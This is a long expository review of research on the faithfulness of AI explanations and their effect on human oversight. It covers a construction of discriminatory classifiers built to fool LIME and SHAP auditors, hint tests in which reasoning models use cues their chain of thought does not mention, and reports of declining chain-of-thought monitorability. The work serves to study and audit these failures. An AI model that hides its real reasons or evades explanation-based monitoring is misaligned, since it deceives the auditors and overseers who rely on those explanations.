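Researchers still find failures with the scrambling test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own new methods, SplitLRP, ranked pixels in almost exactly the same order after the last three layers of a network were randomized. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomizing the weights changed most maps moderately or strongly, but shuffling the image's pixels barely changed most of the gradient-based ones. A map that doesn't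 depend on the weights can't help a developer debug them, so failing the test is a sound reason to reject a method for debugging. The test is much less useful for choosing among the methods that pass.

### Several methods, one decision

Another approach is to apply different explanation methods to the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

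The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but hardly about the exact numbers. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these concerns. Suppose SHAP lists income, debt and age as the top three reasons for a high score, and another method lists debt, income and age, all with the same signs. Feature agreement is 3 out of 3 because both lists contain the same features. Signed rank agreement, which also requires the same position and sign, is 1 out of 3 because only age has the same position in both lists.

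"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods in all 15 possible pairs. Four of the methods used gradients. The other two were KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any model, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom in the other's ranking. For news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most cases. Disagreement was also stronger on a German credit dataset with twenty features than on COMPAS.

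For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when the features were single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which ones they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

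Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that carries over to loans. Suppose a model multiplies two indicators, low income and no debt, and adds 20 points to the risk score only of applicants who have both. If such an applicant is compared with one who has neither indicator, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give 10 points to income and 10 to debt. If the comparison is with an applicant who has an equally low income but some debt, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to income and 20 to debt. Both results are correct for their own comparison, but the officer can't tell which comparison a panel uses unless the panel names it. *GRANITE* (2026) describes interactions like this one as one of two main sources of disagreement. The other is correlation between features, which methods handle differently.

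Some disagreement between explanations comes from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions can still differ. We would expect this from a faithful method if the models reach their predictions in different ways. A bank could therefore replace its credit model and refuse the same people as before, but give them different reasons.

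Researchers need an outside standard to test whether an explanation method is right, rather than whether it agrees with another method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes two attempts to provide one. A 2019 benchmark called ROAR removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. In a 2022 study of chest X-rays, Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings, and all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The X-ray result is harder to interpret, because if a model relied on a label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight that corner and score badly.

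### Models built to look harmless

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a model by running it on artificial inputs. LIME adds random noise to an applicant's details, and KernelSHAP replaces some of them with values from other people. Many of the resulting applicants could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to build models that discriminate against real people but whose explanations show no sign of it.

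They began with a model that used a single sensitive feature. On COMPAS it predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. They then trained a second program to tell real records from artificial ones, and joined the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the discriminatory model and ψ uses only a harmless feature. Defendants get their decisions from f, whereas the explanation method spends most of its runs on ψ. The table shows how often the harmless feature displaced the sensitive one in the explanation.

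| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to deceive LIME reproduced all the decisions of the discriminatory model. SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive. When ψ used two harmless features instead of one, the success rate fell to 67 per cent on COMPAS and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime, because SHAP values must add up to a fixed total and tend to spread over several features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that combines LIME and SHAP.

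Somebody has to build such a model on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations hide discrimination. The COMPAS model also still sorts real defendants by race, which a simple count of its decisions for each group would reveal without any explanation. For a regulator, the lesson of Slack and colleagues is to look at decisions about real people before attributions. An honest developer has a related problem, because training gives a model no information about applicants who could not exist. Its scores for them are more or less arbitrary, yet they still affect the attributions for real applicants.

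### Planting a hint

A self-explanation needs a different test because it is ordinary text and doesn't give a number for each feature. Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Some cues attributed an answer to an expert, and others put the answers in a regular pattern. The models' answers followed the cues, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues.

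Young used a later version of the test, which runs as follows.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with four options, and record its answer, say B.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, say D, and ask the question again with a hint that points to D. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves from something else to D. The hint is then presumably what moved it.
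4. Search the chain of thought for any acknowledgement of the hint, and report the share of cases that contain one.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Young, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not evidence of a more faithful one.

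In early 2026, Young extended the test to twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. The model switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the hinted runs (10,276 of 29,880). The text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

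These models write a chain of thought and then a separate final response, which often gives its own reasons. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An officer who reads only the final response may therefore miss a reason that the model gave in its chain of thought.

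### What counts as acknowledging a hint

All these rates depend on a judgement about what the text has to contain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4 per cent. The rate rose to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three language models voted on the cases where the search found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent. The table compares the last two methods.

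| What the hint claimed | Cases | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's hidden data contain the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Somebody took the answer from a key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

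The professor's opinion is the clearest example of the problem. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned it, but according to the stricter judge, almost half then presented the answer as based on other reasons. A reader of those texts would at least know that the opinion was in the prompt. The ranking of the twelve models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other.

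DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the Anthropic study and 74.8 or 94.8 per cent in Young's data. The hints in Young's data were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies, so the higher scores are not evidence of improvement.

The third step of the test has a further source of error. A model may change its answer simply because the prompt is worded differently, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option by chance. Each kind of hint had 5,976 runs. If 3 per cent of the runs with the "you gave this answer before" hint reached the hinted option this way, they would make up about 180 of its 650 cases. In those cases the hint would not have influenced the answer, so the model would have had no influence to report. Part of the low rate for that hint could therefore be an artefact. Such chance matches would matter much less for the hint about the stolen key,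 which has five times as many cases.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

The hint test detects omissions from the text. Researchers can also test whether the text affected the answer by cutting the text short or changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* with three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They stopped the chain of thought after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had clearly helped.

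Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single-sentence gain was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. The answer rarely changed after it, although the remaining text often contained phrases of doubt and rechecking. Gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after only 13 to 23 per cent of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

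They then corrupted numbers in the text gpt-oss-20b wrote for hard competition problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27 per cent of runs for changes before the boundary and 72 per cent for changes after it.

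The reasoning before the boundary clearly matters in these cases, but the evidence that the later text has no effect is less complete. A real check that confirms an answer also leaves it unchanged, so an unchanged answer after the boundary can't distinguish a real check from a show of one. Heavy corruption of the later text still changed 28 per cent of the answers. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the model could fall back on an intact first half when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later text that might have corrected the earlier ones. It is still safe to conclude that a sentence such as "let me verify this" is poor evidence that any verification took place.

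Other results from 2026 suggest caution with this kind of test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one known to be more faithful by an outside criterion, and measures how far the answer shifts when the chain of thought is removed. The shift was smaller for the more faithful model, when it should have been larger. A possible reason is that a model may use its chain of thought when it is there but also be able to reach an answer without it.

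*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. If two models respond identically to every cut and edit, one because it follows the text and the other because a hidden computation happens to react in the same way, no test based on those responses can tell them apart. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how common the second kind of model is. The paper's experiments are more useful in practice. Across 14,996 chains of thought from eight models, more than 80 per cent of the instability in faithfulness detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector worked almost as well as the paper's own specialised detector, so anyone who reports a verdict from a single run is ignoring an easy improvement.

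Since then, the newest commercial models have come to depend less on written reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Monitorability is how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that the model can do many more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described the chain of thought of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of past models, though still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". If a model does not need the text to reach its answer, the text is less constrained to match the computation. Rates measured on the open models of early 2026 may therefore be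 too favourable to the systems people now use most.

### What incomplete reasoning is still good for

A low mention rate shows that the text leaves out a cause, but the rest of the text may still be true. If a language model gives a low income as its reason for refusal and the payslip contradicts the figure, the officer has found an error, whether or not a colleague's note in the file also influenced the model. Young reports that Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative without being a complete record of the computation.

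The planted hint is also an unusually hard case. It contains the whole answer in a few words, so the model needs no intermediate steps to use it. Scalena and colleagues instead selected problems that the models could not solve without writing out their steps, and altering the early steps changed the answers. The text is probably more faithful when the task is too hard to do without it than when a single cue settles the answer. Many loan files may be closer to the single-cue case, since a postcode or a remark can sway a decision without any calculation.

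The hint test shows that a model can use information without mentioning it in its explanation. So if the explanation doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, the officer has learned very little about whether the postcode affected the model's answer. The officer would learn more by removing the postcode and running the model again, several times if its answers vary.

A faithful text would not necessarily help the officer find wrong decisions either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, divide a chain of thought into steps and work out which earlier steps each one logically needs. They then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on those, and how much it depends on other earlier text. If the two amounts are D₂ and D₁, the unfaithful share is

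D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

Suppose the step "repayments would exceed a third of income" follows from two earlier steps, which state the repayment and the income, but the model's probability of writing it also depends heavily on a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood. D₁ includes that extra dependence. In experiments on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when the dependence behind them was less faithful, but faithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answers were correct. A model can follow its stated steps exactly and still give a wrong answer because one of the steps is wrong. A faithfulness score on the officer's panel would therefore be a poor guide to which files need checking.

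### Reading the network's internal states

The tests on written reasoning use a model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers study the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes in between. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before it produces the next piece. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these lists, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

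Some facts about a model's reasoning are fairly easy to recover from its internal states. Scalena and colleagues trained a small program to use these states to tell whether a model had no answer yet, a provisional one or its final one. On a set of mathematics problems, the program recognised the final answer within two sentences after the model settled on it (the commitment boundary) in 98 per cent of cases for Qwen3-14B and 92 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, but only 62 per cent for Gemma. Detecting this point is useful, for instance to stop the model from writing pages of unnecessary text, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that answer.

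In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal states into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the state would, on average, change what the model goes on to write, so a state can be read as a list of the words it makes more likely. In one set of experiments, the states behind faithful chains of thought stayed associated with words about the question's context, and towards the end with words about checking. Behind unfaithful chains, the context words faded early and words of explanation and reporting replaced them, as if the model were composing a justification and no longer working on the problem.

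A classifier built on these readings reached an average balanced accuracy of about 0.75 for Qwen3 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that judged the Qwen3 texts without access to the internal states averaged 0.575, so the internal states evidently contain information that the text does not.

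The classifier still makes too many errors to be used on single decisions. If one explanation in ten is unfaithful and the classifier is right about 75 per cent of each kind, then among 1,000 explanations it would flag 75 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false. The ground truth is also uncertain. Mohammad and colleagues note that expert annotators supplied the labels in one of the main benchmarks, so a classifier trained on them partly learns what experts consider unfaithful.

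A good score also doesn't show that the explanation about context and checking is right, because methods that tell a reader very different things can fit the data almost equally well. On one benchmark, the full method of Wang and colleagues scored 0.852 for Qwen3. A version without the record of which words appeared scored 0.831, and a plain classifier on the last internal state, which gives no readable explanation, scored 0.819.

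The same ambiguity affects attempts to identify which parts of a network produced an output. A credit model might have two internal units that both detect debts below €2,000, and raise the score if either is active. An explanation that mentions only one of them, whichever it is, would predict every score correctly. Removing either one alone would not change any score, because the other would still raise it. Binder and colleagues describe this general kind of redundancy in image networks, where many parallel paths connect neighbouring layers.

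Removing both units together would reveal the overlap, but a researcher who doesn't know which units overlap has to search through combinations. A layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If a bank relied on an explanation that matched every past decision and removed only the first unit to stop the model penalising small debts, none of the model's scores would change.

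## Experiments that add explanations to automated advice

A bank could test how showing the reasons for a model's recommendations affects its loan officers' decisions. It would randomly divide the officers into two groups and give both groups the same files, all from cases where the bank already knows the right decision. One group would see the model's score and recommendation, and the other would also see the reasons. Random division makes the groups similar in skill and caution, so a clear difference between their decisions would have to come from the reasons.

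Many experiments like this have tested the second link in the argument for explanations, whether people use them to catch errors. Most measure only what people decide after reading an explanation and don't test whether the explanation is faithful.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose each group of officers handles 1,000 files, and the model's recommendation is right for 900 of them. The results might look like this.

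| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 of 900 | 864 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 850 of 1,000 | 884 of 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85.0 to 88.4 per cent even though the officers catch half as many errors, because the reasons make them more willing to accept any recommendation and most recommendations are right. A notice telling officers to trust the model could have the same effect. The bank might mistake the higher accuracy for evidence that the reasons help its officers to check.

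If a is the system's accuracy, the overall change in people's accuracy is

a × Δᵣ + (1 − a) × Δ𝓌,

where Δᵣ is the change when the advice is right and Δ𝓌 is the change when it is wrong. In the example this comes to 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20, or 3.4 points. The average gives nine times as much weight to the cases in which there was nothing to catch. Experimenters who want to know about oversight therefore report the two changes separately.

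Many experiments include a group that gets no advice, to test whether the advice itself helps. In some, participants also give their own answer before seeing the advice, so researchers can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

Splitting the results makes it hard to estimate Δ𝓌 precisely when the system is rarely wrong. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time and each person handles 20 files, each person sees only one wrong recommendation on average. Researchers therefore use less accurate systems or choose cases that the system gets wrong.

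### Two earlier experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had found explanations improved people's decisions only where the system alone was more accurate than both the people and the people working with the system. In that situation people do best by accepting every recommendation, so anything that makes them more compliant looks helpful. Their own study used systems about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Advice from these systems improved decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

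*To Trust or to Think* (2021) lists this experiment among five in which explanations did little to reduce overreliance. When the advice was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without it.

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Saliency maps of the chest X-rays might have exposed the bias, since they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. But adding them recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

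### Medical students with advice from GPT-4o

Language models write explanations in fluent prose, which may persuade people more than a saliency map does. Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied the effect of such explanations in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025). They gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing problems each. Each problem described a patient and offered five drugs, one of them correct. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and divided the points again.

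About half of the students saw only the advice, while the others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. In one problem, a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. GPT-4o recommended atorvastatin, and its explanation went through each of his laboratory results, placed him in a very high-risk category and described the drug as a first-line treatment.

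The payment rule encouraged students to report the probabilities they believed, because exaggerating their certainty would lower their average earnings. For each set of probabilities, a student earned 2 yuan minus the sum of (pⱼ − xⱼ)² over the five drugs, where pⱼ is the probability given to drug j, and xⱼ is 1 for the correct drug and 0 for the rest. A student who gave 80 per cent to one drug and 20 per cent to another earned 1.92 yuan if the first was correct but only 0.72 yuan if the second was.

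GPT-4o was right on 73.4 per cent of the 817 questions in the test bank. The students averaged 61.7 per cent on a short test beforehand, so they had good reason to take its advice. They were told in the instructions that its accuracy was above 70 per cent and that it could be wrong.

The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice. It also separates students whose first choice was right from those whose first choice was wrong.

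| Advice | Student's first choice | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| Wrong | All | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. Since GPT-4o was right about 73 per cent of the time, the net gain was 3.3 points. The 4.9-point estimate is the less certain because it rests on only 1,028 decisions. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points, and a second analysis that allows for differences between students gives 4.4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.6.

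The overall gain is real, but it doesn't show that explanations made the students better at judging the advice. A student who put all 100 points on GPT-4o's recommendation every time would have averaged about 73 per cent, while the best experimental group averaged 72.1 per cent. The explanations moved students closer to always agreeing with GPT-4o, which would have raised their average even if they hadn't judged the advice at all.

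Nearly all the harm fell on students who had been right at first. After wrong advice without an explanation, they gave the correct drug only 35.7 per cent of the time, and adding an explanation lowered that by another 14.4 points. Human oversight relies on people like these, since only someone who has reached a different answer has a reason to override the system. The benefit went almost entirely to students who had been wrong and whom GPT-4o corrected.

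### Equally persuasive when right and when wrong

Khanna and colleagues explain this pattern with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let p be the probability a student first gives to the drug that GPT-4o then recommends, and let μ be GPT-4o's accuracy, with its errors spread evenly over the four other drugs. The student's new probability for the recommended drug is

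pμψ / (pμψ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4), with ψ = exp(λq).

Here q is the explanation's quality as the student perceives it, and λ is the student's susceptibility to explanations. Without an explanation, ψ equals 1 and the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating. A persuasive explanation makes ψ larger, so the student treats the advice as if it came from a more accurate system.

If a student at first gives the recommended drug only 10 per cent, and μ is 0.73, the advice alone should raise this to 55 per cent. An explanation that doubles the weight of the advice would raise it to 71 per cent, 16 points more. A student who began at 40 per cent would go to 88 per cent without the explanation and 94 per cent with it, a difference of only 6 points. In the model, then, an explanation has more effect on people who doubted the recommendation than on those who half agreed with it. The experimental results show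 the same pattern, with the largest changes among students whose first choice conflicted with the advice, whether the advice was good or bad.

In the model, both the benefit and the harm follow from the assumption that explanations are on average equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. The argument for it is that GPT-4o writes its reasons without access to the correct answer. But a writer who doesn't know the answer may still give vaguer reasons in a difficult case, and readers could treat the vagueness as a warning. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, Khanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, which found that explanations between people help accurate information spread, largely because people give richer explanations for correct answers. The students' decisions are consistent with GPT-4o's explanations lacking this difference.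 A direct test would be to have other readers rate how convincing the explanations are, without telling them which advice was right.

Khanna and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to infer, from how far a student's probabilities moved, the accuracy the student must have attributed to GPT-4o. For wrong advice, this implied accuracy was 75.8 per cent without an explanation and 79.2 per cent with one. For right advice, it was 83.9 per cent without an explanation and 88.2 per cent with one. They emphasise that 88.2 per cent is 15.2 points above GPT-4o's true accuracy of 73 per cent. But most of that excess was present without an explanation, and some of it may be reasonable, because a student who recognises a piece of advice as good should give it more weight than the system's average accuracy would justify.

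The effect on confidence is more worrying for oversight. The experiment measured confidence by adding the squares of a student's five probabilities, which gives 1 for complete certainty and 0.2 for none. Explanations raised this score from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong, so the gap shrank from 0.050 to 0.036. People often decide what to recheck by how unsure they are, and explanations made the students' doubt a slightly poorer guide to where the errors were.

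### Advice given as probabilities

Researchers often propose reducing overreliance by showing how uncertain the system is. Half of the students in each group therefore saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw GPT-4o's two best options with a probability for each, such as 70 per cent atorvastatin and 30 per cent fenofibrate. The figures are again the average probability given to the correct drug.

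| | Single recommendation | Two options with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, no explanation | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Advice right, explanation | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Advice wrong, no explanation | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| Advice wrong, explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did more harm when the advice came as probabilities (6.6 points) than when it came as a single recommendation (3.1 points). The standard errors of these estimates are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point difference could be chance. The researchers nevertheless conclude that probabilities make the harm worse, and suggest that a convincing story resolves the doubt that the probabilities created.

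The table also suggests a benefit of showing probabilities. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the correct drug more weight than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. Probabilities without an explanation protected best against wrong advice, and adding an explanation removed most of that protection. A panel designer worried about missed errors would have reason to show probabilities without an explanation, although users would benefit somewhat less from good advice.

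Some of that protection may have come from seeing GPT-4o's second choice rather than its uncertainty. In the paper's model, all the options that GPT-4o doesn't recommend are equally likely, so the two formats contain the same information. But the students who saw probabilities also learned GPT-4o's second choice, which could help them whenever it was the correct drug. The probabilities themselves seem to have been a poor guide to whether GPT-4o was right. In the cases where it was most confident, it was right 74.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than its overall rate.

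### How far to trust the figures

The earlier version of the paper reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same 3,855 decisions, with an overall gain of 3.2 points. With an accuracy of 73.4 per cent, those effects would give an overall gain of only about 1.9 points. The later version's figures are consistent with each other. The earlier version also gives a loss of 14.4 points and a gain of 13.8 as the effects on students who were unsure at first, but the later version gives almost the same two numbers for students who were right or wrong at first. The main effects have the same direction in both versions, which is the best reason to believe them, but their exact sizes are less certain than the reported precision suggests.

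Khanna and colleagues report that showing explanations to everybody would be worth $1.82 billion, which they calculate by multiplying the 3.3-point gain by 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per diagnostic error. The product is actually about $182 billion. Neither figure is reliable, because both extrapolate from one experiment with students and exam questions to medicine worldwide.

They also estimate that showing explanations only to less competent doctors would be worth 43 per cent more than showing them to all, but this doesn't follow from their data. The estimate relies on a gain of 4.7 points among the half of the students who did worse at first. If the other half saw no explanations and gained nothing, the average gain over everyone would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from showing explanations to all. A bank that wanted to limit explanations to its less experienced officers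 would need better evidence than this.

It is also unclear how well students represent doctors. Khanna and colleagues expect doctors under time pressure to rely on explanations even more. But experience could make doctors rely on them less, since a doctor who has prescribed a drug for twenty years has more knowledge to check an explanation against. The experiment offers only weak evidence on this. Students who began with good answers but little confidence lost 12.4 points to explanations of wrong advice, the largest loss among the four groups compared, but the differences between groups when the advice was wrong were not statistically significant.

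### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

An experiment with real proposals avoids some of these problems. MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, receives many more submissions than it can support, so screeners first remove those below a minimum standard. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 screeners as they made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals for health equity projects. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, 72 of the screeners were experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 came from a wider community.

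The experiment had three conditions: no AI assistance, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and the same recommendation with a rationale written by the model. Each screener worked under two of the three. Lane and colleagues describe these rationales as plausible narratives that give no real insight into the model's reasoning.

Screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The earlier paper's analysis found that AI assistance made them 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended failure on objective grounds, meaning measurable facts. When it recommended failure on subjective grounds such as novelty, screeners followed explained recommendations 12 points more often than unexplained ones. Experts reacted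 the same way as other screeners.

A likely reason is that screeners can check a factual claim against the submission but have no document against which to check a claim that an idea lacks novelty. Similarly, a loan officer can check "the income is below the threshold" against the loan file, but not "the business plan is unconvincing." Mouse-click records fit this interpretation. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale to read. But the clicks can't show what caused the overrides, because someone who already doubts a recommendation has more reason to click around.

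The agreement figures can't show whether the decisions were good and, unlike a drug question, a funding proposal has no correct answer. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which summarises a 2026 revision of the study, decisions were measured against the judgements of four human experts. A false negative is a proposal that a screener rejected but the experts would have passed. An "error" here means a disagreement with these four people, who might be wrong about an unusual idea.

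The 2025 paper found that screeners who received AI recommendations outperformed those who did not, whether or not the recommendations included rationales, and that the rationales brought no further improvement. The revision, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales.

According to Okoone, screeners in both AI conditions agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who never saw its recommendations and agreed only by coincidence. So the rationales seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. The main change was that people became more willing to accept a recommended rejection. This removed some weak proposals that would otherwise have got through, but it also substantially increased false negatives.

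Later reviewers may still reject a weak proposal that passes the first screening, but they never see a good one that fails it. Similarly, a bank finds out when a borrower defaults but rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. If explanations mainly strengthen recommendations to refuse, the mistakes they cause will be the kind that the bank's records don't show.

### Whether people stop looking

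Wright quotes the revised paper's conclusion that explanations "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override is a correct rejection of bad advice. Whether people also verified less is a separate question, and answering it requires a record of what they looked at.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they considered AI advice about a nurses' shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide about. The explanation replaced some of their own checking, as the theory of automation bias would predict.

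Users checked less when the advice came with an explanation, but the explanation did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. They also liked having it, and four of them said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. The users may not have needed the checking they skipped, in which case the explanation did no harm, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a few extra mistakes. Either way, asking the users for their opinions would have given the designers a better impression of the explanations than the users' decisions justified.

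Explanations can also make people override automated advice more often without making them better at it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations showed the system relying on gender and others showed it relying on information relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when the explanation showed reliance on gender, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. A model's use of gender is a good reason to distrust it, but doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong or what the right one would be.

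### Longer explanations and higher confidence

If fluent text is persuasive in itself, longer explanations should persuade people more. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) by asking participants to read a language model's answers and explanations, then estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate or help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

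That last ability is called discrimination, and it is separate from the average level of confidence. Suppose a reader has an average confidence of 70 per cent in right answers and 60 per cent in wrong ones. If longer explanations raise these figures to 80 and 70, the reader is more confident but discriminates no better. Officers who responded this way would accept more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, as in the example of the 1,000 loan files.

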